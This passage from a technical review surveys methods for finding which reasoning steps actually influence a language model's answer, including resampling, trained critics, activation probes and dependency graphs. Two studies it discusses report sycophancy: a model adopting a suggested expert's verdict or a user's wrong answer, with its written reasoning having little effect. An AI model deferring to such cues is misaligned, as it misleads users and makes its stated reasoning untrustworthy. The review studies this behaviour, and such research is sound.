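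A logically required step, like the one in Du and colleagues' Boolean expression, can have almost no advantage. Suppose a model is evaluating "not (true and false)". In 99% of rollouts it works out that "true and false" is false and answers correctly, and in the rest it answers wrongly. Then V is 0.99, Q is 1, and the advantage of the correct step is 0.01.

Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the step adds almost nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. If a weaker model got the same step right only half the time, it would have an advantage of 0.5. Advantage therefore depends on the model as well as the text. A judge who doesn't know how reliable the model is can check the step's logic but has to guess its advantage.

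### Finding the consequential steps

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is greater than 0.1 in either direction. They generated ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems and sampled 50 rollouts after every step. They then pool rollouts from neighbouring steps to find the jumps:

1. Record the share of rollouts at each step that reach the outcome.
2. Divide the trace into stretches where this share is roughly level. A changepoint algorithm finds the best-fitting division, with a penalty for each extra boundary. The penalty is high enough that at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change get a boundary.
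3. At each boundary, pool the rollouts in the stretches on either side and calculate how probable each size of jump is, given those rollouts.
4. Keep the boundary if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 0.1, and if the data place the jump at a single step.

For example, suppose 52% of rollouts from the steps before a boundary reach the outcome, and 66% of rollouts from the steps after it do. With ten steps on each side, each group has 500 rollouts, and the probability that the true jump exceeds 0.1 is about 90%, so the step fails. With 25 steps on each side, the probability is about 98%, so the step passes.

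Across four sets of traces, the algorithm proposed 17,310 boundaries for self-advantage. Of these, 10,061 had large enough jumps, and 7,563 of those also belonged to a single identifiable step. The median jump was about 0.31. In simulations, the method found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15, so the steps it leaves unlabelled include some with real, moderate effects.

Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential when Qwen3-1.7B answered without its long-reasoning mode, and about 0.5% were with it. Responses to hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while those to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems often contained none.

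Du and colleagues also found that the chance of a correct answer was above one half at every step in 24% of traces without the long-reasoning mode and 61% with it. They infer that the improvement comes from problems the model has effectively solved before its response begins. That goes too far, because a rollout from the beginning includes all the reasoning that follows. A high value at the start shows that the model will reason reliably, but the model may still need that reasoning to reach the answer. In the bottles problem, for example, it might reach 1,187 in nearly every rollout from the question alone, yet give that answer only 5% of the time when forced to answer immediately.

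Another experiment shows that plausible reasoning in a response is weak evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, choosing posts where online readers had clearly said yes. In one version of the prompt, they added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The model reached that verdict in 37% of cases without the added sentence and 95% with it. Responses averaged 19 steps without the expert's opinion and 16 with it, but the share containing a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the opinion included, the model still weighed the poster's intentions and the harm done, but in most cases none of this affected its verdict.

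### How the judges did

Developers use language models to find errors in traces and to reward individual steps during training. Both uses assume that the models can recognize the steps that matter. Du and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen family as judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's self-advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Unlike Wei and colleagues' prompts, the prompt defined self-advantage. It also included a warning that most steps have little effect.

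Accuracy would be useless here, because a judge that called every step inconsequential would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead rank the steps by the size of the judge's estimates and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of the steps covered so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With 2% of steps consequential, it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one.

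Suppose two of the 100 steps in a trace are consequential. If a judge ranks these two first and tenth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/10 at the second, and the PR-AUC is roughly the average of these precisions, 0.6. If it ranks them tenth and fortieth, the PR-AUC is about 0.075.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about three or four times chance level. Du and colleagues also had the judges estimate the probability of the final answer before and after each step, then subtracted one estimate from the other. The results were no better than chance for judges of any size.

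The labels contain sampling error, so even a perfect judge would not score 1. To estimate the noise ceiling, Du and colleagues ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. That ranking scored about 0.6, nine times the best judge's score. A judge that ranked steps by their true advantages could score higher, because the ranking from half the rollouts also contains sampling error.

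The judges improved with scale, so a frontier model much stronger than Qwen3.6-27B might close some of the gap. But it would still have to estimate how often a different, weaker model makes a particular mistake.

### Training a critic

A judge can learn about the other model's habits from examples. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on measured values from 80% of the responses to five sets of problems. Each trained critic outputs an estimate of the value after each step, and the change from one step to the next is the estimated advantage. The table shows how the critics did on the remaining 20%.

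| | Traces ending in a wrong answer | Traces ending in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision in the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

In wrong traces, more than half of the steps that the critics ranked highest were consequential, which is close to the noise ceiling. In correct traces, about nine in ten of the highest-ranked steps were false alarms. The largest critic did little better than the smallest. Critics trained on traces from Qwen3-8B showed the same difference between wrong and correct traces.

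Du and colleagues warn that the figure for wrong traces may be inflated, because the consequential step in these traces is often one where the model states its answer, and a critic can recognize such a step without following the mathematics. For example, suppose a model is wavering between several wrong answers. When it writes "so the answer is 20", the chance that its final answer will be 20 might rise from 30% to nearly 100%.

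The results for the other kind of advantage, towards the correct answer, support this warning. In the example, "so the answer is 20" hardly changes the chance of a correct answer, so it would no longer count as consequential. When Du and colleagues trained and tested critics on this kind of advantage, consequential steps in wrong traces became rarer, at 0.3–1.2% of steps. Relative to chance, the critics did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones. The labels for correct traces are the same under both definitions, so the critics' apparent skill with wrong traces seems to have depended largely on steps that determined which wrong answer the model gave.

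Another explanation from Du and colleagues is that an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that makes a solution possible. The mistake is visible in the text, but to recognize the decisive step in a correct solution, a critic has to know that the model would often have missed it.

### Looking inside the model

Even if judges can't find the important steps by reading, the model's activations might contain a usable signal. Scalena and colleagues had already used probes on activations to detect whether a model had settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of each step's importance in the activations of five reasoning models.

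They count a step as important, and part of the trace's core, if it remains after a series of deletions. They kept only traces that ended correctly on problems the model could rarely answer without reasoning. From each trace they removed sentences that gave the answer away and everything after the point where the model could already answer. They then deleted more steps one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the model was still correct in at least four of five forced answers and the shortened text was still something the model might plausibly have written.

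The size of the core depends on the order in which one tries deleting steps. Trying the least important steps first should leave a smaller core. Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders, and the table gives the range of average core sizes across the five models, as a percentage of the original number of steps.

| Order of deletion | HARP (competition problems) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.1–32.1% | 21.8–33.4% |
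| Ranked by Gemini-2.5-Pro from the text | 31.7–41.4% | 31.4–42.5% |
| Ranked by gradients inside the model | 23.0–28.1% | 18.0–30.8% |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the gradients consistently identify the smallest core. The gradients did so in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but their advantage over random deletion in those nine was only 2 to 4 percentage points. Random deletion did better for Olmo-3 on HARP.

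More surprisingly, Gemini's ranking was worse than random in all ten. Perhaps Gemini ranked restatements to be deleted first because they seemed redundant. But a sentence that restates several earlier results can replace all of them, so deleting it early forces the procedure to keep the originals.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish core steps from removable ones using the model's activations as it processed each step. They used equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right in 80–84% of cases, without access to later text. Gemini was right in at most 60%, even though it read the whole trace, including how the model later used each step.

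A probe trained on labels from gradients might only learn to reproduce the gradients, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with labels from the random order of deletion. Accuracy was still 75–83%. It fell to 50% when they assigned the labels at random.

Some details make the task easier than it sounds. Nikankin and colleagues used only the clearest cases, leaving out steps that the procedure had first kept and later deleted. They also report each probe's best accuracy over the course of training. They seem to have divided individual steps, rather than whole traces, between training and testing, so a probe could have learned something about a trace from its other steps.

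The comparison with Gemini is also uneven. Only the probes learned from labelled examples. The prompt told Gemini to call a sentence essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it, while the labels record whether the model could still answer.

### When no single step matters

Before settling on this procedure, Nikankin and colleagues tried changing one step at a time and leaving the rest of the trace in place. They changed the step in four ways:

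- deleting it
- replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots, to the same length
- replacing it with a paraphrase by another model
- replacing its activations with an average of those it produces when it follows parts of ten unrelated traces.

In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps even when an important one was changed. They also measured how far each change shifted the activations of later steps. Deletion and filler usually caused larger shifts than the other two changes, but the steps did not fall into distinct types based on the size of the shift.

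These null results are a strong case of overdetermination, and they affect what "important" means in the rest of the paper. The model needs a core step once most of the other steps have been deleted, but in the complete trace that step may be as dispensable as any other. The core can also change with the order of deletion. For example, when two lines both contain the number 1,187, the procedure can remove whichever it tries first, and the other becomes important.

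Some labels are odd, possibly because of this procedure. In one list of examples, "Let's compute vectors." is labeled important, while "Let's analyze region." is labeled removable. Nikankin and colleagues present such pairs as evidence that wording is a poor guide to importance. But the shortened text had to remain plausible, so a sentence with no content could also have been kept because the next line read oddly without it.

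Like other deletion tests, this one can leave a plan with a large advantage out of the core and include a routine calculation with no advantage.

### Do activations contain something the text lacks?

A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed calculation, so anyone with the text and the model can reproduce them. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about importance than the text does, but this can't be literally true.

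They had each model read the other models' traces and trained probes on the reader's activations. These probes predicted the labels about as well as probes on the writer's activations, so the information must be available from the text to any model that can follow the mathematics, even if prompting a model for its opinion does not reveal it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model read the step without the problem and the earlier reasoning.

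The distinction between judging the text and using activations isn't sharp for Du and colleagues' critics either, because a critic computes activations as it reads the text and learns to turn them into a score. The smallest critic started as a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the model that had written the traces. Its poor results on correct traces are therefore also evidence about what training can extract from activations, although it read each trace as part of a judging prompt.

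The difference between 80% accuracy for the probes and a PR-AUC of 0.1 for the critics mostly reflects differences between the tests. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of consequential steps and 80% of the others. Among 1,000 steps, 20 of them consequential, it would flag 16 consequential steps and 196 others, so only 7.5% of its flags would be right. To compare probes and critics fairly, researchers would need to train them on the same labels and test them on whole traces, with consequential steps as rare as they really are.

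*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, comes closer to Du and colleagues' question because its probes predict importance scores computed by resampling. It argues that the probes' success suggests the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement, but this doesn't follow, because a probe can also learn an artifact. For example, if a scoring method favoured early sentences, a probe could predict the scores by detecting each sentence's position.

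Comparisons with simple methods that use no activations help to rule this out, but the results are mixed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) studied conversations in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a science question. It used 20 rollouts per sentence to find "anchors", sentences that change the model's accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes on activations did better than a classifier based on word frequencies by 15.2%. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the word-frequency classifier did better by 8.7%, perhaps because that model stores some information in components the probes did not read.

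In all four of their models, anchors that committed the model to the user's wrong answer were easier to tell from ordinary sentences (73–78% accuracy) than anchors that committed it to the correct one (64–72%). This resembles the critics' difficulty with correct traces. However, the number of anchors is hard to reconcile with their definition. Duszenko and colleagues count 1,462 sentences that committed R1-Distill-Llama-8B to a wrong answer in 101 traces, or more than 14 per trace, while their traces average about 20 sentences. The model's accuracy can't fall by 50 points 14 times in one trace unless it repeatedly recovers in between.

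*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows why probes need to be compared with simple rules. It tested probes for locating the step where a model's reasoning fails, and in an experiment at the 8-billion-parameter scale, a rule based on length, with no access to activations, did better in every training run. Nikankin and colleagues did compare their probe with simple features, predicting importance from a step's position, length, numbers, repetition of earlier steps and typical phrases. Together, these features did better than chance but much worse than the probe, so the probe's signal does not come only from a step's position or length.

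## Dependency graphs drawn from the text compared with measured ones

A reader can mark which earlier steps each step uses, instead of rating how much each step matters. This produces a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. In the invented bottles trace, a reader would draw arrows from the plan to both calculations, from the first calculation to the second, and from the second to the check and the final answer. The graph describes how the written argument fits together. Researchers can then test whether the model's predictions depend on the same links.

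### Drawing a graph from the text

Bogdan and colleagues used a single prompt to have GPT-4o sort sentences into categories and draw a dependency graph by listing, for each sentence, the earlier ones it directly depended on. For example, the list for a calculation based on a plan in sentence 4 and a rule in sentence 5 would be [4, 5].

Some of the instructions conflict. The prompt tells GPT-4o to be conservative and mark a link only when a sentence clearly uses an earlier result or idea, but also to be as comprehensive as possible. Links are supposed to be direct dependencies, but one of the prompt's examples links sentence 13 to sentence 7 only because sentence 13 uses sentence 11, which uses sentence 7. The prompt also tells GPT-4o to make sure a path leads from earlier sentences to the final answer, so such a path is weak evidence that those sentences contributed to the answer.

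The model that writes the reasoning can also mark which earlier steps each step depends on. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026) has a model add a note such as "[D: 0, 1]" to each step, meaning that the step depends on steps 0 and 1. But the model generates the note as text too, and it may be wrong about what the step relied on.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, use a more detailed scheme. They split each trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then prompt Llama-3.1-8B to classify the relation between every pair of steps (inference, background information, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none) and rate its strength from 0 to 10. A trace of 62 steps, the average for one of their models, has 1,891 pairs.

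They then trained a classifier to predict from the graph alone whether the final answer was correct. For a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on science questions, it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a prediction based only on length. The classifier gave more weight to early planning steps in correct traces, and to steps that combine many earlier ones in incorrect traces. The weight on planning resembles the resampling result for plans. But as Banfi and colleagues point out, these weights show how the classifier makes its predictions, not how the model that wrote the trace reached its answer. For example, a hard problem might cause both a wrong answer and a trace with many steps that combine earlier ones.

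To check the links, two people and a language model labeled 95 pairs, and their majority label matched Llama's in 85.3% of cases. This shows that different readers interpret the text similarly, but none of them could see whether the original model had used the links. The agreement rate also isn't an estimate for a whole trace, because the sample contained similar numbers of pairs from most categories. Of the 19 pairs that Llama labeled unrelated, the other annotators linked three. At that rate, a trace with 1,700 such pairs would have about 270 missing links, though 19 pairs is a very small sample.

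Some datasets supply the correct dependencies. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) uses questions that require two to four lookups, some of which need the results of others. It scores the links by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect graph. When the models only had to connect the given steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.994 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.899. When they also had to write the steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the links and Llama-3.1-70B recovered 61%, falling to 34% on questions with four lookups.

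A strong model can identify dependencies accurately when someone has already divided a short task into steps. Liu and colleagues treat the graph as output, not as the model's hidden reasoning. A perfect score means the graph matches what the task requires, even if the model reached its own answer another way.

### Predicting the graph from attention suppression

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph drawn from the text with measured influence. It divides traces into steps, each a sentence or part of a sentence, and labels each step with one of eight functions, such as planning, reasoning, restatement or reflection. The arrows between steps have 14 possible labels. An "infer" arrow leads from a premise to a result, an "execute" arrow from a plan to the step that carries it out, and a "verify" arrow from a statement to the decision to check it. For each step,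 the annotator looks for the smallest set of earlier steps that contains enough information to judge it.

Four of the paper's authors annotated 31 traces, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement on the arrows had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Gemini models then annotated another 1,260 traces. The best model matched the human arrows less well, with an F1 of 0.65.

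Lee and colleagues then computed attention-suppression scores for traces that QwQ-32B had written for AIME problems. They treated the highest-scoring pairs of steps as predicted arrows and calculated precision and recall at different cutoffs. QwQ's AIME traces averaged 456 steps, which form about 104,000 pairs. A typical step has one or two arrows leading to it, so fewer than 1% of pairs have an arrow, and choosing pairs at random would give a precision below 1%.

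The scores did better than random choice, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the nearest one, two, three or more steps before it, regardless of their content. The result was the same for QwQ on science questions, and for Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, on both sets of problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores correlate positively with the arrows mainly because of the distance between steps.

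### How distance can create agreement

Two measures can agree simply because both favor nearby steps. A reader links neighboring steps because each step in an argument usually builds on the one before it. Attention suppression gives neighboring steps high scores partly because the wording of one sentence helps predict the next.

Suppose a trace has 100 nearby pairs of steps and 1,000 distant ones. A reader links 50% of the nearby pairs and 4% of the distant ones. Attention suppression gives high scores to 60% of the nearby pairs and 10% of the distant ones, and within each group the scores are independent of the reader's links.

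| | Linked pairs among those with high scores | Linked pairs among those with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Distant | 4 of 100 (4%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All | 34 of 160 (21%) | 56 of 940 (6%) |

Across all pairs, those with high scores are more than three times as likely to have a link as the others. Among pairs at a similar distance, however, the score does not help predict which ones have a link. Choosing the 100 nearby pairs would find 50 links (50% precision), compared with 34 links (21% precision) from choosing the high-scoring pairs.

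The ReasoningFlow result does not prove that real scores are this uninformative, because the scores and the nearest-step rule could perform equally well while finding different arrows. A better test would compare pairs at the same distance, for example by checking whether, among pairs five steps apart, linked pairs have higher scores than unlinked ones.

Distance also complicates the comparison between attention suppression and resampling. Bogdan and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more closely for sentences fewer than five apart. Limiting the comparison to these pairs reduces the effect of distance but doesn't remove it, because influence falls most steeply over the first few steps.

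Two features of the ReasoningFlow comparison make disagreement between the text-based and measured graphs more likely. The annotation prompt for the Gemini models includes the statement that a step usually draws on nearby earlier steps, which favors the nearest-step rule. The scores also average logarithms, which can hide a large effect on a single number.

Overdetermination can also make the two graphs differ, even when the model follows the argument exactly. When several steps state the same premise, annotators following the guidelines for inference arrows link only the original. In the bottles trace, the arrow to the final answer comes from the second calculation, but blocking attention to that line would change little because the check also contains 1,187.

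Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs of steps that had very high suppression scores but no arrow between them in the graph drawn from the text. Annotation errors explained seven of these mismatches. In the other 23, the steps had no connection in the text or only a distant one through other steps. Where there was a distant connection, the graph and the scores only partly disagreed.

The mismatch also limits what a graph drawn from the text can show about influence. Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces are "unused", meaning they do not connect to the final answer. In most of the 30 they checked by hand, the model had changed its strategy or corrected the error. An error that prompts a correction has influenced the trace, even if the final argument doesn't rely on it.

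### Proofs with known dependencies

Measured dependence matches logical dependence much better in simple proofs. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, tested GPT-4o on 50 PrOntoQA problems, the puzzles about invented categories. Each comes with a proof that shows which premises every step needs. To test a premise, Nakamura:

1. Replaces the category it assigns with a new invented word, in every premise where that category appears.
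2. Runs GPT-4o again and reduces each step's conclusion to a standard form, such as is(Stella, bunkus).
3. Repeats the run with the premise reworded but its meaning unchanged.
4. Counts a step as dependent on the premise if the new word changes its conclusion and the rewording does not.

Suppose the premises are "Stella is a bonkus" and "Bonkuses are bunkuses", and the step concludes that Stella is a bunkus. Replacing "bunkus" with "zqbunkus" changes the conclusion, so the audit detects that the step depends on the second premise. To test the first premise, the audit replaces "bonkus" with "zqbonkus" in both premises. Stella is still a bunkus, so the audit misses this dependency.

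The audit found 150 dependencies, missed 33 and reported 39 that were not in the proofs. Its precision was 150/189 = 0.794 and its recall 150/183 = 0.820, so

F1 = 2 × 150 / (2 × 150 + 39 + 33) = 0.806.

All 33 missed dependencies involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Stella is a bonkus". Excluding these premises raises recall to 100% and F1 to 0.885. The perfect recall is less impressive because the audit replaces the word that the step's conclusion should contain, so a model that follows the premises has to change its conclusion. Comparing the text of the steps without converting them to a standard form gave an F1 of 0.787.

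Nakamura also reports a "right answer, wrong reasoning" signal in 66% of the problems, where at least one step did not respond to a premise it needed. But every case came from the blind spot for premises that introduce an individual. Even a perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusion after that replacement, so the signal is not evidence of wrong reasoning. Another version of the test changed the word only in the premise under test, which breaks the chain of categories. Combining the two versions and filtering out knock-on effects raised recall to 0.895 and F1 to 0.819.

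This success may not carry over to free-form reasoning. Nakamura limits the results to formal problems whose steps a program can parse, and the program still failed on 12% of the comparisons. Counting these and other unscored cases as failures lowers F1 to 0.703. In a long mathematics trace, replacing "prime" with an invented word would change the problem, and "Let's try a different approach" contains no category to replace. The model also rewrites its reasoning after each change. In a short proof, the new steps usually correspond to the old ones, but in a long trace the model could switch to a different approach, leaving no corresponding steps to compare.

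The audit also measures how steps depend on premises in the prompt, not on one another. Most free-form traces have no known proof to check against, so researchers would have to compare the measurements with a graph that a reader drew from the text. If the two disagreed, it would be unclear which was wrong.

### Whether a step follows and whether the model used it

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, use "causality" to mean that a step follows logically from the steps before it. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one middle step of each so that it no longer followed. Three other models acted as judges. In one test they assessed a single step given the steps before it, and in the other they searched the whole solution for an error.

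| Judge | Rejected the altered step | Rejected the original step | Located the altered step in the whole solution | Reported an error in the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were fairly good at assessing a given step but worse at finding the faulty one, and they often reported errors in correct solutions. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect score would not show that a judge can recognize influence between steps. The later steps existed before the rewrite, so the altered step can't have influenced them. A judge can correctly reject that step without identifying what the later steps relied on.

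The two judgments can also differ in an unedited trace. The check in the bottles trace follows logically but doesn't affect the answer. A miscalculation can determine the answer even though it doesn't follow logically.

Mittal and Arike blur this distinction when they explain their choice of steps. They altered only steps that people had marked as correct and as advancing the solution, and they cite *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, as showing that such steps have an outsized causal effect on the answer. But that paper sorted sentences by function, not by correctness or usefulness. In its resampling experiments, calculations, which often advance a solution, affected the answer less on average than plans and expressions of doubt.

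## How far the measures agree across traces

A graph drawn from the text can't show which measure of influence is right, so researchers also compare the measures with one another. For each of their twenty mathematics traces, Bogdan and colleagues had two matrices of sentence-to-sentence effects, one from resampling and one from attention suppression. They ranked the sentence pairs in each matrix by effect and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

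The correlation between the two methods was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20. Both methods were also compared with the attention each sentence receives from receiver heads. For this comparison, each sentence's effects were averaged over all sentences at least five sentences later, using absolute values for the resampling effects. The correlation between receiver-head attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

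| Methods | Items ranked | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling | All sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | Sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

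### A weak relationship with a consistent sign

Squaring a Spearman correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that a linear prediction from the other explains. That share is 4% for a correlation of 0.20 and about 12% for 0.34.

If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a Spearman correlation of 0.20, the methods would rank two randomly chosen sentence pairs in the same order by strength about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. About 18% of the pairs in one method's top tenth would also be in the other's, compared with 10% by chance, so the methods would give mostly different short lists of the strongest links.

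A weak correlation can still have the same sign in nearly every trace because a typical trace contains thousands of sentence pairs. Even if those pairs carried only as much information as 100 independent pairs, a true correlation of 0.20 would come out positive about 98% of the time. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, at least 19 of 20 independent traces would come out positive only about once in 50,000 attempts. The traces aren't fully independent, since each of the ten problems supplied two, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The same consistency could arise if both measures tend to give nearby sentences higher scores.

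Individual traces also differ from the average. If the confidence interval reflects ordinary variation among the twenty traces, their correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.16 and would range from slightly below zero to about 0.5.

### Different quantities, noise and faulty scores

Two methods can agree weakly because they measure different quantities, because their estimates are noisy, or because at least one of them is faulty. More rollouts would reduce only the noise.

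Two measures can rank steps differently even when both are exact. Du and colleagues showed that a step's advantage equals its filtered difference (the comparison with only the other steps the model might have written) multiplied by the chance that the model writes something else. Suppose the model would write step X 90% of the time and step Y 20% of the time, and their advantages are 0.05 and 0.20. Their filtered differences are then 0.05/0.1 = 0.50 and 0.20/0.8 = 0.25, so Y ranks higher by advantage but X ranks higher by filtered difference.

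On every dataset Zhao and colleagues examined, many steps had very different scores for necessity and sufficiency, the two halves of their True Thinking Score. The scores differed even though both halves use the same altered numbers and take the answer's probability directly from the model, without sampling many rollouts.

Resampling captures total effects, while attention suppression targets direct ones. The methods also treat negative effects differently. In the page-number problem, writing down the total for the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. That link would rank near the bottom by signed resampling score, but suppression would give it a high score if the model's predictions changed a lot, because KL divergence has no sign. Bogdan and colleagues describe taking absolute values for the comparison with receiver heads, but not for this one. If they used signed values here,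 the 0.20 understates how far the methods agree on which links are strong.

Receiver-head and attention-suppression scores correlate at only 0.19. Sampling noise can't explain this, because neither method involves sampling. Either the methods measure different things, or at least one measures its target badly. Averaging logarithms can hide a large effect on a single number, and receiver-head scores depend partly on a sentence's position. Recomputing the correlations with ordinary averages, and among sentences at similar positions, would show how much these known faults contribute.

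### Correcting for noise

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than random error. Random error weakens correlations, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

As an illustration, assume a reliability of 0.5 for resampling and 0.9 for attention suppression. The observed 0.20 then implies

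0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.67 ≈ 0.30.

The correction raises the shared variation from 4% to about 9%, but it relies on assumed reliabilities, not measured ones. Suppression gives almost exactly the same result each time on the same text, so its reliability could be close to 1, which would lower the corrected correlation to 0.28. The reliability of resampling matters more, as shown in the next table, which keeps suppression's reliability at 0.9.

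| Assumed reliability of resampling | Corrected correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 44% |

Noise alone could explain the disagreement between the methods only if the reliability of resampling were about 0.04. The reliability could plausibly be well below 0.5, because most pairs of sentences in a long trace probably have little effect on each other. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.03 for the true effects and 0.05 for the sampling error, the reliability is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.26.

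Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher for nearby sentences because resampling comes closer to measuring direct effects at short distances. Noise may also help explain the difference, since nearby sentences tend to have larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from the same amount of noise. If the true correlation were 0.40 at every distance, a resampling reliability of 0.28 for all pairs and 0.80 for nearby pairs would produce the observed correlations of 0.20 and 0.34.

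Researchers could replace these guesses with a measurement by splitting the rollouts at each sentence in half, computing a matrix from each half, and correlating the two matrices. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.33 would imply a reliability of about 0.5. The correction would still be approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

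### Scores that repeat and scores that are right

Du and colleagues tested whether a second measurement would reproduce their labels for consequential steps. They randomly divided the 50 rollouts at each cut into two sets of 25, identified consequential steps using one set, and checked whether those steps passed the same test with the other.

They compared their changepoint method with a separate significance test for each step, which uses only the rollouts just before and just after that step. The table shows the share of selected steps that passed again, with the trace's own final answer as the outcome.

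| Model that wrote the traces | Changepoint method | Separate test for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, long-reasoning mode | 97.1% | 10.3% |

With results for the correct answer as the outcome also included, the rates ranged from 97% to 99% for the changepoint method and from 10% to 37% for the separate tests.

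The separate tests flagged three to ten times as many steps, but most of those flags appear to be noise. The direction of the effect agreed between the two sets of rollouts in only 51–69% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If real effects always kept their direction and false ones did so half the time, only 2–38% of the flags would be real. The flagged effects also shrank to 15–59% of their original size in the second set of rollouts, so an apparent shift of 0.30 would on average become 0.05 to 0.18. They shrank because selecting the largest measured effects favors those inflated by random error. The score of the top-scoring sentence in a resampled trace should be inflated in the same way, though less with 100 rollouts than with 25.

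Some correctly flagged steps fail because the test is too weak to detect their effect. With 25 rollouts on each side, a real shift from 35% to 65% would reach ordinary statistical significance only a little over half the time. The changepoint method's rate is high partly because the method keeps fewer than half of the boundaries it first proposes. That rate applies only to the steps it labels, not to the moderate effects it leaves out.

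A good measure must be repeatable, but repeatability doesn't establish validity, which is whether the measure captures what it is meant to. A score based only on a sentence's position in the trace would repeat perfectly without measuring influence. The changepoint method can also repeat the mistake of attributing a gradual rise to a single step, because the rollouts before and after that step will differ in the second set too, and the label will pass again.

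### What each method favors

The next table compares the main methods. A "pass" means running the model once over existing text.

| Method | What it measures | What it holds fixed | Cost | Highest-scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Change in the immediate answer once a step is added | Text before the step | At least one short answer per step | Calculations |
| True Thinking Score | Change in the eventual answer's probability when a step's numbers change | Earlier steps, either intact or altered | Four short tests per step | Later steps, on average |
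| Counterfactual importance | Change in final answers when the model writes something different | Text before the step | About 100 rollouts per step | Plans and expressions of doubt |
| The stricter score from *Thought Branches* | The same, when the idea never returns | Text before the step | Repeated rounds of rollouts | Plans, compared with statements about survival |
| Advantage | Change in the chance of one outcome, compared with the average continuation | Text before the step | 50 rollouts per step | Doubts, with self-checks or calculations |
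| Receiver heads | Attention from later sentences | The whole trace | One pass | Plans, doubts and self-checks |
| Attention suppression | Change in next-token predictions | The wording of the whole trace | One pass per step | Steps just before the predicted text |
| AttriCoT | Fall in the log probability of later text | All the other text | One pass per step | Steps just before the scored text |

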